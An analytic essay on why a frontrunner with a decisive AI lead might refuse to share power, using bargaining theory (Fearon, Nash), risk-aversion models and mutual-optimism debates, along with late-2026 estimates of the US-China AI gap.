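# Why a frontrunner with a decisive AI lead might refuse to share power

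## What a decisive lead is, and what sharing power would mean

Several states and companies are competing to build the most capable AI, and one may get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer stop it from doing as it liked. Some writers on AI governance want whoever is in the lead to agree in advance to share power with the rest. The leader may not want to, because it may see little to gain from bargaining with rivals it expects to beat. Political scientists similarly ask why two sides ever go to war when they could divide what is at stake and avoid the losses of fighting.

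The frontrunner is the state, company or faction that is ahead in developing the most capable AI. A laggard is a rival that is behind but can still compete, resist or do damage. A rival that could do none of these things would have very little to bargain with.

### The decisive lead

The idea of a decisive lead goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered in *Superintelligence* (2014) what would happen if one AI project pulled far ahead of all the others. His term is a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an edge, in technology and other areas, big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder might never use that advantage, and Bostrom treated whether it would go on to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, as a separate question. A lead is not decisive if the other actors could join forces and hold out against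 the frontrunner.

Having the best AI model is not enough for a decisive lead, partly because it does not guarantee economic dominance. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies and separately tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Better technology helps the leader deploy more widely, deployment yields experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more chips and data centres. By Sytsma's definition, the leader has a decisive economic advantage only if these loops keep widening the gap, so that the follower becomes less and less able to contest the leader's position. Economists disagree about how long a lead in AI would last. The analysis leaves out failures to control AI and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so it describes what could happen if the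 technology works as its owners intend.

Having better AI does not guarantee military dominance. A model that finds holes in an enemy's software can be used as a weapon immediately, but many other military uses of AI depend on drones, missiles and factories that take time to build. A laggard with nuclear weapons could also do terrible damage to a frontrunner with far better AI.

Political dominance, the power to make rules that others obey, requires courts, police, allies and widespread willingness to comply. A company can have excellent models and little of this power. Anthropic's Claude models are among the best in the world. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how the company fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply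 chain risk, even though the US military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran at the time.

### Who the frontrunner could be

The usual candidates for a decisive AI lead are two states, the United States and China. By Segal's figures, the United States had forty notable AI models in 2024, China had fifteen and Europe had three. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent.

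But companies are building these systems, not governments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do most of the leading work in the United States, where private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks that a laboratory with superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every field, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. On that view, a company could be the frontrunner and its own government one of the laggards.

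The frontrunner could also be a faction, such as a president's office and a security service acting without the legislature, or a chief executive and the few engineers who control access to the model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, lists as one of them a human takeover by "whoever controls superintelligence", which could be a group much smaller than a country or a firm.

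Who the laggards are depends on who leads. If the US government leads, the main laggard is China. If an American laboratory leads, the laggards are other laboratories, including Chinese ones, and the US government, which can regulate the laboratory or try to take it over. If a faction leads, the laggards are its own colleagues and fellow citizens, and sharing power with them might simply mean obeying the constitution. The argument for refusal treats the frontrunner as one actor with one set of aims, which probably describes a small faction better than a country.

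### The contest in late 2026

The United States leads China, but the size of the lead depends on who measures it and how. The latest overall estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) on 3 December, is 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. Earlier official estimates were larger. In May the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model from June with an OpenAI model from the previous December, which implies a gap of about six months. Britain's AI Security Institute, which looks only at hacking tasks, estimated in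 July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since. Some of the fall from eight months to three therefore probably comes from the choice of tests rather than from Chinese models catching up. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind, while CAISI got its larger number with a set of tests that included some non-public ones. Raschka's comparison also leaves out whatever the laboratories have not released. Chinese developers owe part of their progress to American models and chips, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, so the gap might look different if American companies slowed down.

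A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the leader can do. To compare models, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stood 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times as high. Its advantage varied widely between tests. GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of hacking challenges and DeepSeek's model an estimated 32 percent, while on a test of graduate-level science they scored 96 and 90 percent. None of this shows a decisive lead in Bostrom's sense. The argument for refusal is about an actor that has such a lead or believes it soon will.

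### Four things that people call sharing

People who want the frontrunner to share power can mean different things. They may want it to give others a vote on what AI it builds and how it uses that AI, or a veto over its next training run. They may want others to have a guaranteed share of resources, such as permanent ownership of part of the world's computing power. They may only want others to have access to the benefits or to the technology itself, through cheap medicines, cash payments or the use of the frontrunner's models. Or they may want the frontrunner to develop AI more slowly than it could.

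Power sharing means giving others lasting control over decisions or resources that the frontrunner could have kept, through votes, vetoes or guaranteed shares of resources. Benefit sharing means giving others income, services or technology while keeping control. Pacing, the kind of restraint that matters most in the current debate, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive uses the word in this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he says he wants capabilities to advance at a rate at which "risk prevention has time to keep up".

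An actor can give others benefits and restrain itself while keeping all of its power. Suppose that a company with a decisive lead sells its medical AI to every hospital in the world at cost, pays a tenth of its profits to poorer countries, and holds back its next model for a year so that safety researchers can study it. Other people benefit, but they have no vote in the company and no claim on its data centres, and the directors can end all of these policies at their next meeting. The company would be sharing power if it gave a foreign government a key needed to start any training run, or signed over a fifth of its computing power to rivals who kept the machines on their own soil, because it might not be able to get back what it had given up.

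Leaders in the AI contest have mostly talked about restraint. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Anthropic has since let in outside evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the rules that keep advanced American chips out of Chinese hands. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. Such a protocol can bind both countries to certain precautions without giving either a say in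 what the other builds.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Letting others use a model through an account is benefit sharing, because the frontrunner can close the account. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is closer to handing over power because, as AISI notes, nobody can recall a model after its release. Restraint also involves giving up power once somebody else can enforce it. A company that slows down because it thinks this wise keeps its power, but if it slows down because a foreign inspector can switch off its machines, it has given that inspector's government a veto.

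### The argument for refusal

With these terms in place, the case for refusing to share power is short:

1. The frontrunner expects to win if it makes no bargain.
2. Winning will cost it little.
3. Any bargain on offer gives it less than it expects to win.
4. A bargain gives it nothing else that it needs.

So the frontrunner refuses.

The frontrunner wins if it defeats its rivals in a war, if they give in without a fight, or if it outgrows them until their consent no longer matters. The harm it might suffer in the contest includes sabotage, cyberattacks, lost trade and unrest at home, as well as any fighting.

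All four premises are about the frontrunner's own view of its situation, so it would still refuse if it were wrong about its lead or about what its rivals would do to resist. It doesn't have to be especially greedy, either. A government that believes the world would be better off under its direction can reason the same way as one that only wants to be rich, because both would see any share they give away as a loss.

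A laggard can offer to stop resisting. This matters a lot to a frontrunner that might lose or that would suffer badly in winning. It matters very little to one that expects an easy victory, so even a small share of power seems like a lot to give up in return. The laggard can also offer things that victory would not bring. It might help keep AI systems under control or accept the frontrunner's authority as rightful. The frontrunner might also care about treating others fairly for its own reasons. The fourth premise rules out all of these further reasons to share power. The argument fails without it, because a frontrunner that was certain to win with few losses could still want something that only a willing partner can give.

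The conclusion is only about power sharing. A frontrunner that accepted every premise could still, without giving up control, pay for other people's medicines out of kindness or slow its research because it worried about its own safety.

A bargain can also fail even when the frontrunner wants one. Suppose the laggards offer to end their resistance now in return for a permanent third of the votes. Once the frontrunner has won, it will have the power to take those votes back and quite possibly a reason to do so. The laggards can foresee this, so they have little reason to give up anything for the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer the deal to a fight and still be unable to make it, without either having refused to share power.

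The problem gets harder as the lead grows, which is a reason to start early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI (AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work) arrives among the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. It proposes spreading data centres and the key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries now. Each of those countries would then have some control over the machines inside its borders, even if the frontrunner later broke the agreement.

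## The smallest share a confident frontrunner would accept

The argument for refusal assumes that any bargain on offer gives the frontrunner less than it expects to win. But laggards who expect to lose have good reason to make a generous offer. The standard model of bargaining before a war, from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), implies that some division of the stakes will usually suit both sides better than fighting.

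### The bargaining range

Suppose a frontrunner and a laggard are dividing something worth 1, such as the world's resources after advanced AI arrives. If they fail to agree, they contest it and the winner takes everything. The frontrunner wins with probability p, and each side loses something in the contest, called its conflict cost. On average, the frontrunner gets p minus its conflict cost from a contest, and the laggard gets 1 − p minus its own.

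The frontrunner's minimum acceptable share is p minus its cost, and it should accept any guaranteed share above that. By the same reasoning, the laggard should let the frontrunner have any share up to p plus the laggard's cost. Fearon calls the space between these two limits the bargaining range. In his example, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

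A confident frontrunner might have a 0.9 chance of winning everything in a conflict (p = 0.9), with each side losing 0.05 to the conflict itself. The frontrunner then expects 0.85 from conflict, so it needs at least that share in a deal. The laggard expects 0.05 (a 0.1 chance of everything, less 0.05), so it will concede up to 0.95. Any deal that leaves the laggard between 0.05 and 0.15 makes both sides better off than conflict. The frontrunner would accept a deal in that range but refuse an equal split.

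The width of the range is the sum of the two costs and doesn't depend on p, so high confidence makes the available deals lopsided but doesn't eliminate them. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the range moves from 0.45–0.55 to 0.85–0.95.

With the same costs, the laggard loses all its bargaining power once p passes 0.95. At p = 0.97, for example, a contest is worth −0.02 to the laggard, so it would do better to surrender and get nothing. The frontrunner could then demand everything and get it without a fight.

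Fearon also measures the costs of a contest relative to the value of winning, so the same damage counts for less when the prize is bigger. If the prize is control of the most powerful technology ever built, even a very destructive contest might have a small relative cost, which would push the frontrunner's minimum share up towards p.

### What different rules would give the frontrunner

People who want power shared usually have a rule in mind, such as one vote for each country or equal shares for everyone. Most familiar rules would give a confident frontrunner much less than 0.85. In the table below, the United States is the frontrunner, p is 0.9 and both costs are 0.05.

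| Rule | Share for the United States | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 193 UN members | 0.5% | refuses |
| By population, whole world | about 4% | refuses |
| By population, United States and China only | about 20% | refuses |
| Equal shares for two sides | 50% | refuses |
| By present AI computing power, whole world | 75% | refuses |
| By present AI computing power, United States and China only | 83% | refuses, narrowly |
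| By chance of winning | 90% | accepts |
| Nash bargaining solution | 90% | accepts |

The rows on computing power use Segal's figures for May 2025. Other measures of present power would give different results. The United States, for instance, produces only about a quarter of the world's economic output. Any rule that divides power according to what each side has now has the same weakness for the frontrunner, which compares the offer with what it expects to have later. The faster its lead is growing, the worse such a split will look.

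Dividing the spoils by each side's chance of winning avoids this problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's model to AI, gives the example of a strong country with an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one. Both would gain if the weak country handed over 80 percent of the expected spoils without a fight. This split falls inside the bargaining range as long as fighting would do each side some harm.

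The best-known formal rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* in 1950. It measures each side's gain from a deal relative to the disagreement point, which is what each side would get if they failed to agree. The solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. A deal that gives one side nearly all of the gain scores badly, because the other side's gain is close to zero and so is the product.

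Here the disagreement point is 0.85 for the frontrunner and 0.05 for the laggard. They save the remaining 0.10 by not fighting, and the product of their gains is largest when they split it equally. So the frontrunner ends up with 0.90 and the laggard with 0.10. The rule divides only the savings equally, while the odds of winning determine how the rest is divided. If both sides would get nothing without an agreement, the same rule would give each of them half of the total.

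The Nash solution also favours whichever side would suffer less in a contest. If the frontrunner's cost were 0.02 and the laggard's 0.08, the frontrunner would get 0.93. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to study relations between humans and AI, but its reasoning applies equally to countries. If talks fail, a side may end up with less than it had to begin with, so a peaceful agreement that both accept can leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never dealt with each other. Mohseni also uses a version of the rule that gives one side extra weight for advantages such as patience or speed of action. With enough extra weight, the frontrunner's share would rise from 0.90 towards 0.95, the most that the laggard would concede.

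Other formal rules do little for the laggard because they start from the same disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) compares Nash's rule with two of them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller gain. With the numbers here, both again give the frontrunner 0.90. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends a rule that maximizes the sum of gains once they are on a common scale. Every deal in the range has the same sum in this case, so that rule would not choose among them. Sákovics and co-authors build a rule for any number of parties on the idea that the agreement depends on how open conflict would end.

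A frontrunner that "refuses to share power" may only be refusing a particular rule for sharing it. A government that would never accept one vote per country, or parity with its main rival, might still give up a tenth of the total to avoid a contest. If advanced AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, a tenth of it would be ten times the size of the whole economy today. But people who care about equality would probably still call the result domination, and the model gives no reason to think it is fair, since it only describes what each side would accept.

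### When each further share is worth less

All of this assumes that the frontrunner values every tenth of the total equally. Most people don't value money that way. A person's first million dollars changes their life much more than their tenth million does, and the same could be true of a government's share of the world. If so, a large guaranteed share is worth nearly as much as everything, and the frontrunner has less reason to gamble on getting the rest.

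In a simple model of diminishing returns, a share x of the total has a value of x to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1, returns do not diminish. At a = 0.5, a quarter of the total is worth half as much as the whole. At a = 0.1, returns diminish very steeply, and one percent of the total is worth 63 percent as much as the whole.

This calculation leaves out losses from conflict for now. The gamble gives the frontrunner everything, worth 1, with probability p, and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is p. A guaranteed share s is worth s^a. The smallest share the frontrunner would accept is the one that makes these two values equal, which is s = p^(1/a).

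| Winning probability | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

At p = 0.9, the frontrunner accepts an equal split only if its returns diminish quite steeply, with a below about 0.15. A frontrunner with a = 0.1 would gladly accept one. But if the same frontrunner becomes 99 percent sure of winning, it would accept no less than about 90 percent, even though it is just as cautious as before. When p is close to 1, the share it will give up is roughly its chance of losing divided by a, which in this case is 0.01 / 0.1, or about 10 percent. The smallest share it would accept therefore depends heavily on whether its chance of winning is 90 percent or 99 percent, which are easy to confuse in practice.

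This also explains why a deal might be possible early in the contest and impossible later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China commit in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. At a = 0.5, an actor with a 20 percent chance of winning would accept as little as 4 percent. Once one of them has won, its p is 1, and it would accept nothing less than everything, whatever the value of a.

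Real people may be even more cautious than the right-hand column. Economists measure this caution with an index of relative risk aversion. In the formula above, the index equals 1 − a, so it is always below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the index is usually above 1 for individuals, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, ending up with nothing would be infinitely bad, so the frontrunner would accept any share, however small, to avoid the slightest risk of it.

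Losers usually keep something, which weakens this argument for sharing. Suppose the frontrunner has an index of 1.4 and would keep 1 percent of the total if it lost. Its minimum acceptable share is then about 0.34 at p = 0.9 and 0.88 at p = 0.99, close to the figures for a = 0.1. If it would keep only a ten-thousandth of the total, its minimum at p = 0.99 drops to about 0.44. The minimum therefore depends heavily on how bad losing would be, even when the frontrunner is almost sure to win. However, the figure of 1.4 describes how people value their own income, and a government could value power quite differently.

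The damage from conflict lowers the minimum further, by an amount that depends on what is lost. The frontrunner with p = 0.99 and a = 0.1 would accept about 0.90 if conflict did no damage. If fighting destroyed 5 percent of the resources that the winner gets, the minimum would fall only to 0.86, because an actor with such steep diminishing returns places little value on the last 5 percent. If instead the fighting killed people whose lives it valued 5 percent as much as total victory, the minimum would fall to about 0.54. So an actor that places little value on extra resources has the strongest reason to avoid killing people to get them.

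The laggard's caution also works against it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* works through a case in which two agents divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first agent values every slice equally, while the second is more cautious and has diminishing returns with a = 0.5. Nash's rule gives the first agent two thirds of the pie, because the cautious agent gets most of its satisfaction from the first few slices and will settle for less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the cautious agent slightly more, leaving the first agent with about 62 percent.

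The same thing happens when the frontrunner's chance of winning, p, is 0.9. If conflict causes no losses and each side values every additional bit of share equally, the only possible deal gives the frontrunner exactly 0.90. If the laggard instead has a = 0.5, it would accept a certain share as small as 0.01 over a 10 percent chance of everything. Any frontrunner share between 0.90 and 0.99 is then possible, and Nash's rule gives about 0.95. The laggard's caution makes a deal easier to reach but reduces its share from 0.10 to about 0.05.

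### Would a very rich frontrunner still want more?

Nobody knows how steeply the value of extra resources would diminish for a government or company about to control most of the world's resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that great wealth could leave people with nearly linear preferences, meaning they would value twice the resources about twice as much.

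The argument starts from the fact that people want many things, some of which are much easier to satisfy than others. Someone with little money spends it on food and housing. Extra spending on these soon stops adding much, so as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on wants where the returns diminish more slowly. After advanced AI, the people making the big decisions might be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Nearly all of their resources would then go to whichever want had the most slowly diminishing returns, even if it had been a minor interest before.

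Selfish wants can be linear too, though some people hope that linear wants will turn out to be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies like a collector, or want bigger monuments than a rival has. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that billionaires have around $16 trillion, which could bring in perhaps $800 billion a year, and that they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent, of that income. This is some evidence that wealth does not turn people into altruists. It is much weaker evidence that they value the other 94 percent linearly, since people may hold on to a fortune out of habit or to keep control of a company.

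If a frontrunner has linear preferences, a is 1 and the smallest share it would accept is p, minus any losses from conflict. Trade might not help, because two groups with linear preferences and incompatible plans for the same resources have little to offer each other. The Forethought essay is fairly optimistic about trade between groups that want different things. For example, one group might want our galaxy and another might be happy with all the rest.

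The opposing argument is that most of what people and countries want would take only a small share of what advanced AI could produce. A government that wants its citizens to be healthy, rich and safe from invasion might manage all of this with a tiny fraction of those resources. The engineer Eric Drexler argues along these lines in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 essay about how the prospect of rapid growth could reduce conflict. He assumes logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. If the total stays fixed, an actor with half of it gains a lot by taking 90 percent. If the total grows a thousandfold, keeping half is already an enormous improvement, and taking 90 percent instead would increase the actor's gain in utility by less than a tenth.

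This reasoning works less well for a frontrunner that is nearly certain to win. Suppose it now has half of the world's resources and, if it lost, would keep them but get no share of the growth. With Drexler's assumptions and no conflict costs, the smallest share of the new total it would accept is about 47 percent if it puts its chance of winning at 90 percent, but 93 percent if it puts that chance at 99 percent. Growth makes a compromise attractive here because the loser misses out on a thousandfold gain, a risk that matters little to an actor that sees almost no chance of losing.

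Growth has a stronger effect if it depends on the deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that countries should prefer cooperation if it helps the world reach abundance safely, because a smaller fraction of a much larger total can be more than they would expect to get by competing. If an agreement doubled the total, even a frontrunner with linear preferences and p = 0.9 would accept 45 percent of the doubled total, provided it believed that it could not get the same growth by winning.

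A frontrunner probably has some wants that are easily met and some that are not, and the balance between them matters more than the exact shape of the curve. Suppose a government could meet all its ordinary aims with 1 percent of the world's resources, and that these aims make up 80 percent of the value it places on total victory. The other 20 percent comes from unlimited ambitions, whose value rises in proportion to the remaining resources it gets. At p = 0.9 it would accept half of the world's resources, which would give it all of the 80 percent and about half of the 20. At p = 0.99 it would want about 95 percent. It would settle for 1 percent only if the share of value from its unlimited ambitions were smaller than its chance of losing, so a very confident frontrunner would be easy to satisfy only if it had almost no such ambitions.

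In a model from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips that could enforce treaties, the value of winning the AI race relative to a cooperative agreement depends heavily on how states value resources. If they value resources linearly, winning is worth between 2 and 10 times as much as the agreement, depending on the share the agreement would have given them. If they care little about anything beyond keeping their present position, winning is worth about as much as the agreement. The study treats 1.5 times as a reasonable upper figure.

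Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, which the study also includes, a state that valued winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement would refuse to join if its chance of winning were above two thirds. A state with a 90% chance of winning would join only if it valued winning less than about 1.11 times as much as the agreement. But the deal in the model is very equal, and a laggard could offer a reluctant leader better terms.

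The desire for control over other people may be harder to satisfy than the desire for resources. Drexler accepts that some goods are valuable only because others have less of them, and that the wish for power over others remains a problem even when there is plenty for everyone. A government can have all the hospitals it wants and still feel unsafe while a rival can overrule it. It might then share benefits generously, since it would give up little that it cares about, but still refuse to give anyone a veto.

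The Forethought essay also points out that if people struck a bargain now, many could get most of what they want from goods that quickly lose their appeal as they get more of them. Once people are very rich and care mainly about their remaining, roughly linear wants, they will be much harder to satisfy.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the prize however they like. If one side must end up with total control, no outcome falls between 0.85 and 0.95, and a contest may be rational for both. Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle. Governments can usually link one issue to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to divide construction contracts without a war. With p = 0.9, a lottery that gave the frontrunner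 a nine in ten chance of control would suit both sides, provided the loser accepted the result. *Rational Bargaining* discusses whether randomising is a good way for two people to decide who gets an item they cannot split.

Politics can rule out such solutions. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns. Two governments could in principle take turns controlling an AI system, but it is hard to imagine a frontrunner handing it over when its rival's turn came.

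Computing power is easier to divide than control over decisions, because a tenth of the world's AI chips is a definite number of machines. A tenth of the votes in a body that decides by simple majority may give the laggard no influence at all, while a veto lets it block everything. The study of treaty-enforcing chips describes a design in which the chips would accept new operating rules only if all the parties, or some large fraction of them, signed. Requiring every signature would give even the weakest party a veto, while requiring only a fraction could leave some parties with no say. Neither version gives a laggard close to the model's recommended 5 to 15 percent of control, so the frontrunner might refuse both even though it would agree to a tenth of the resources.

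Fearon also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. A leader who valued total domination far more than near-domination would have an a above 1. At a = 2 and p = 0.9, with no conflict costs, that leader would accept no less than about 0.95, while a laggard that valued each additional unit of share equally would concede at most 0.90. Fearon thinks few leaders have valued total domination this much, with Hitler a possible exception, but the Forethought essay allows that some very rich actors might.

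There may also be more than two parties. If the frontrunner keeps at least 0.85, the laggards have at most 0.15 to divide among them, and they might fail to agree on a joint offer even if each wanted one.

Even if a suitable division exists, the two sides may not find it or keep to it. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in fighting. And a suitable division exists only if the two sides' estimates of p are reasonably close. If the frontrunner thinks it has a 90 percent chance and the laggard puts its own chance at 30 percent instead of 10, the frontrunner will accept no less than 0.85 and the laggard no less than 0.25. Those shares add up to 1.10, which is more than there is to divide.

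## Overconfidence about winning

Neither side knows the frontrunner's true chance of winning, so each uses its own estimate to decide which terms to accept. A deal is possible only if the frontrunner's estimate exceeds the laggard's by no more than the two sides' combined conflict costs.

Suppose the frontrunner puts its chance of winning at 0.95, the laggard puts the frontrunner's chance at 0.70, and each would lose 0.05 of what is at stake by fighting. The frontrunner demands a share of at least 0.90, but the laggard concedes at most 0.75. No division suits both because their estimates differ by 0.25, while their combined losses from fighting would be only 0.10. A deal would have been possible if they had agreed on either estimate, with the frontrunner receiving at least 0.90 if both had believed 0.95, or between 0.65 and 0.75 if both had believed 0.70.

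The deal fails whichever side is mistaken. If the frontrunner's true chance of winning is 0.70, it has turned down 0.75 for a contest worth 0.65. If its true chance is 0.95, the laggard has turned down 0.10 for a contest worth nothing to it. Overconfidence does the most harm when both sides expect to lose little in a contest, because larger expected losses can make up for the disagreement. If each side expected to lose 0.15, the frontrunner would accept 0.80 and the laggard would concede 0.85, so they could reach a deal.

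### Why rivals disagree about who would win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that crises usually end in fighting when the two sides disagree about their relative power. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. It can occur even when one side thinks it will probably lose. In the example, the laggard gives itself a 30 percent chance of winning, while the frontrunner gives it only 5 percent.

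History seems to support Blainey. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera concluded that some false optimism about relative power came before every major war since 1740, according to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (2023). In the Second World War, for instance, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated Germany, which underestimated Britain and the Soviet Union. But a list of wars is weak evidence without a matching list of crises that ended peacefully, because leaders may have been just as optimistic in those. Losers also tend to look foolish afterwards, even if they had a reasonable chance and were unlucky.

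Blainey's account doesn't explain why sensible leaders would keep disagreeing when they could tell each other what they know. Fearon answers that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. A laggard that had found a way into the frontrunner's data centres could prove its strength by describing the method, but the frontrunner would then close the hole. If the laggard only hinted that it had a way in, the frontrunner would have little reason to believe it, because a laggard without one would drop the same hints. The frontrunner would have similar trouble proving how good its unreleased models were. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence, though it treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

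Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that rational rivals would learn from each other's willingness to fight. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins, the other loses the same amount, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody gains or loses.

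Neither Alice nor Bob ever agrees to play, however well they roll. A 4, 5 or 6 beats a random roll more often than it loses, but Bob can work this out too, so he only agrees to play if he has at least a 4. Alice therefore cannot win with a 4, and the same reasoning stops Bob from playing his. Once neither plays a 4, a 5 cannot win either. That leaves only the 6s, and two 6s tie, so the players would pay the fee for nothing.

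When two countries each have a secret report on their own strength, a rival's readiness to fight suggests that its report was good, so each side should become less confident. Fey and Ramsay proved that mutual optimism cannot cause war if both sides know that war is wasteful, either side can choose a settlement instead, neither doubts that the other has decided to fight, and both held the same beliefs before they received their private information. The result holds even if leaders ignore some unwelcome news, but it can fail if their initial beliefs differed.

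Two well-informed governments could start out with quite different beliefs about how much a better AI model would help in a conflict, even if neither kept secrets from the other. Generals planning a tank battle can study earlier tank battles, but no country has ever used a decisive lead in AI against another.

In their 2011 reply, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar dispute another of these conditions. In Fey and Ramsay's models, one side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight, but in a real crisis, a country that dislikes the terms on offer can attack anyway. They therefore defend the standard model, in which one side makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights.

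In that model, a frontrunner can end up in a conflict without making a mistake. Suppose it does not know whether the laggard is weak, with a 5 percent chance of winning, or strong, with a 30 percent chance. Fighting still subtracts 0.05 from each side's payoff, so a weak laggard would settle for nothing, while a strong one would fight unless it got at least 0.25. The frontrunner can offer 0.25, be sure of peace and keep 0.75. Offering nothing lets it keep everything if the laggard is weak, but leads to a contest worth 0.65 to it if the laggard is strong. Offering nothing is better on average unless the frontrunner thinks the laggard is more than about 71 percent likely to be strong. If it thinks the two types are equally likely, offering nothing is worth 0.825 on average and leads to conflict half the time.

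Slantchev and Tarar count a frontrunner that makes this gamble as optimistic, and in their simple model war happens only when both sides are optimistic in this sense. Fey and Ramsay replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) that in a wider range of models, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The disagreement is partly about what counts as optimism.

A frontrunner can refuse to share power by continuing to build, without anyone else's consent, so its situation is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model than to the dice game. It should still learn from what the laggard does. In the example, only a strong laggard would reject an offer of 0.10, so a frontrunner that had put its chance of winning at 0.95 should lower it to 0.70 after a rejection. It would learn less if the laggard might have refused out of pride or because it expected the frontrunner to break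 its word.

Fighting can also correct a mistaken estimate. Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that wars go on because the two sides disagree about who will win, and that they can settle once their estimates converge. A frontrunner that lost the first few rounds of a cyber conflict could still make a deal. But if a single jump in capability decided the contest, neither side would have time to revise its estimate.

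### Picking the plan that looks best

A frontrunner with unbiased advisers can still overrate its chances because of how it chooses between plans. Dan Altman (2015) described this problem in *The Strategist's Curse*. A government will overrate some of its plans and underrate others. It tends to reject the plans it has underrated and carry out the ones it has overrated, so the plans it uses are worse, on average, than it believes.

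Decision theorists call the same effect the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. The estimate of each option's value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average, even though none of them is biased.

Suppose a government has ten plans for defeating its rivals, each with a true 70 percent chance of success, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 85 percent. With a conflict cost of 0.05, the government will then demand at least 0.80, although the true odds justify only 0.65. A laggard that knew the true odds and had the same cost would concede no more than 0.75, so the deal would fail.

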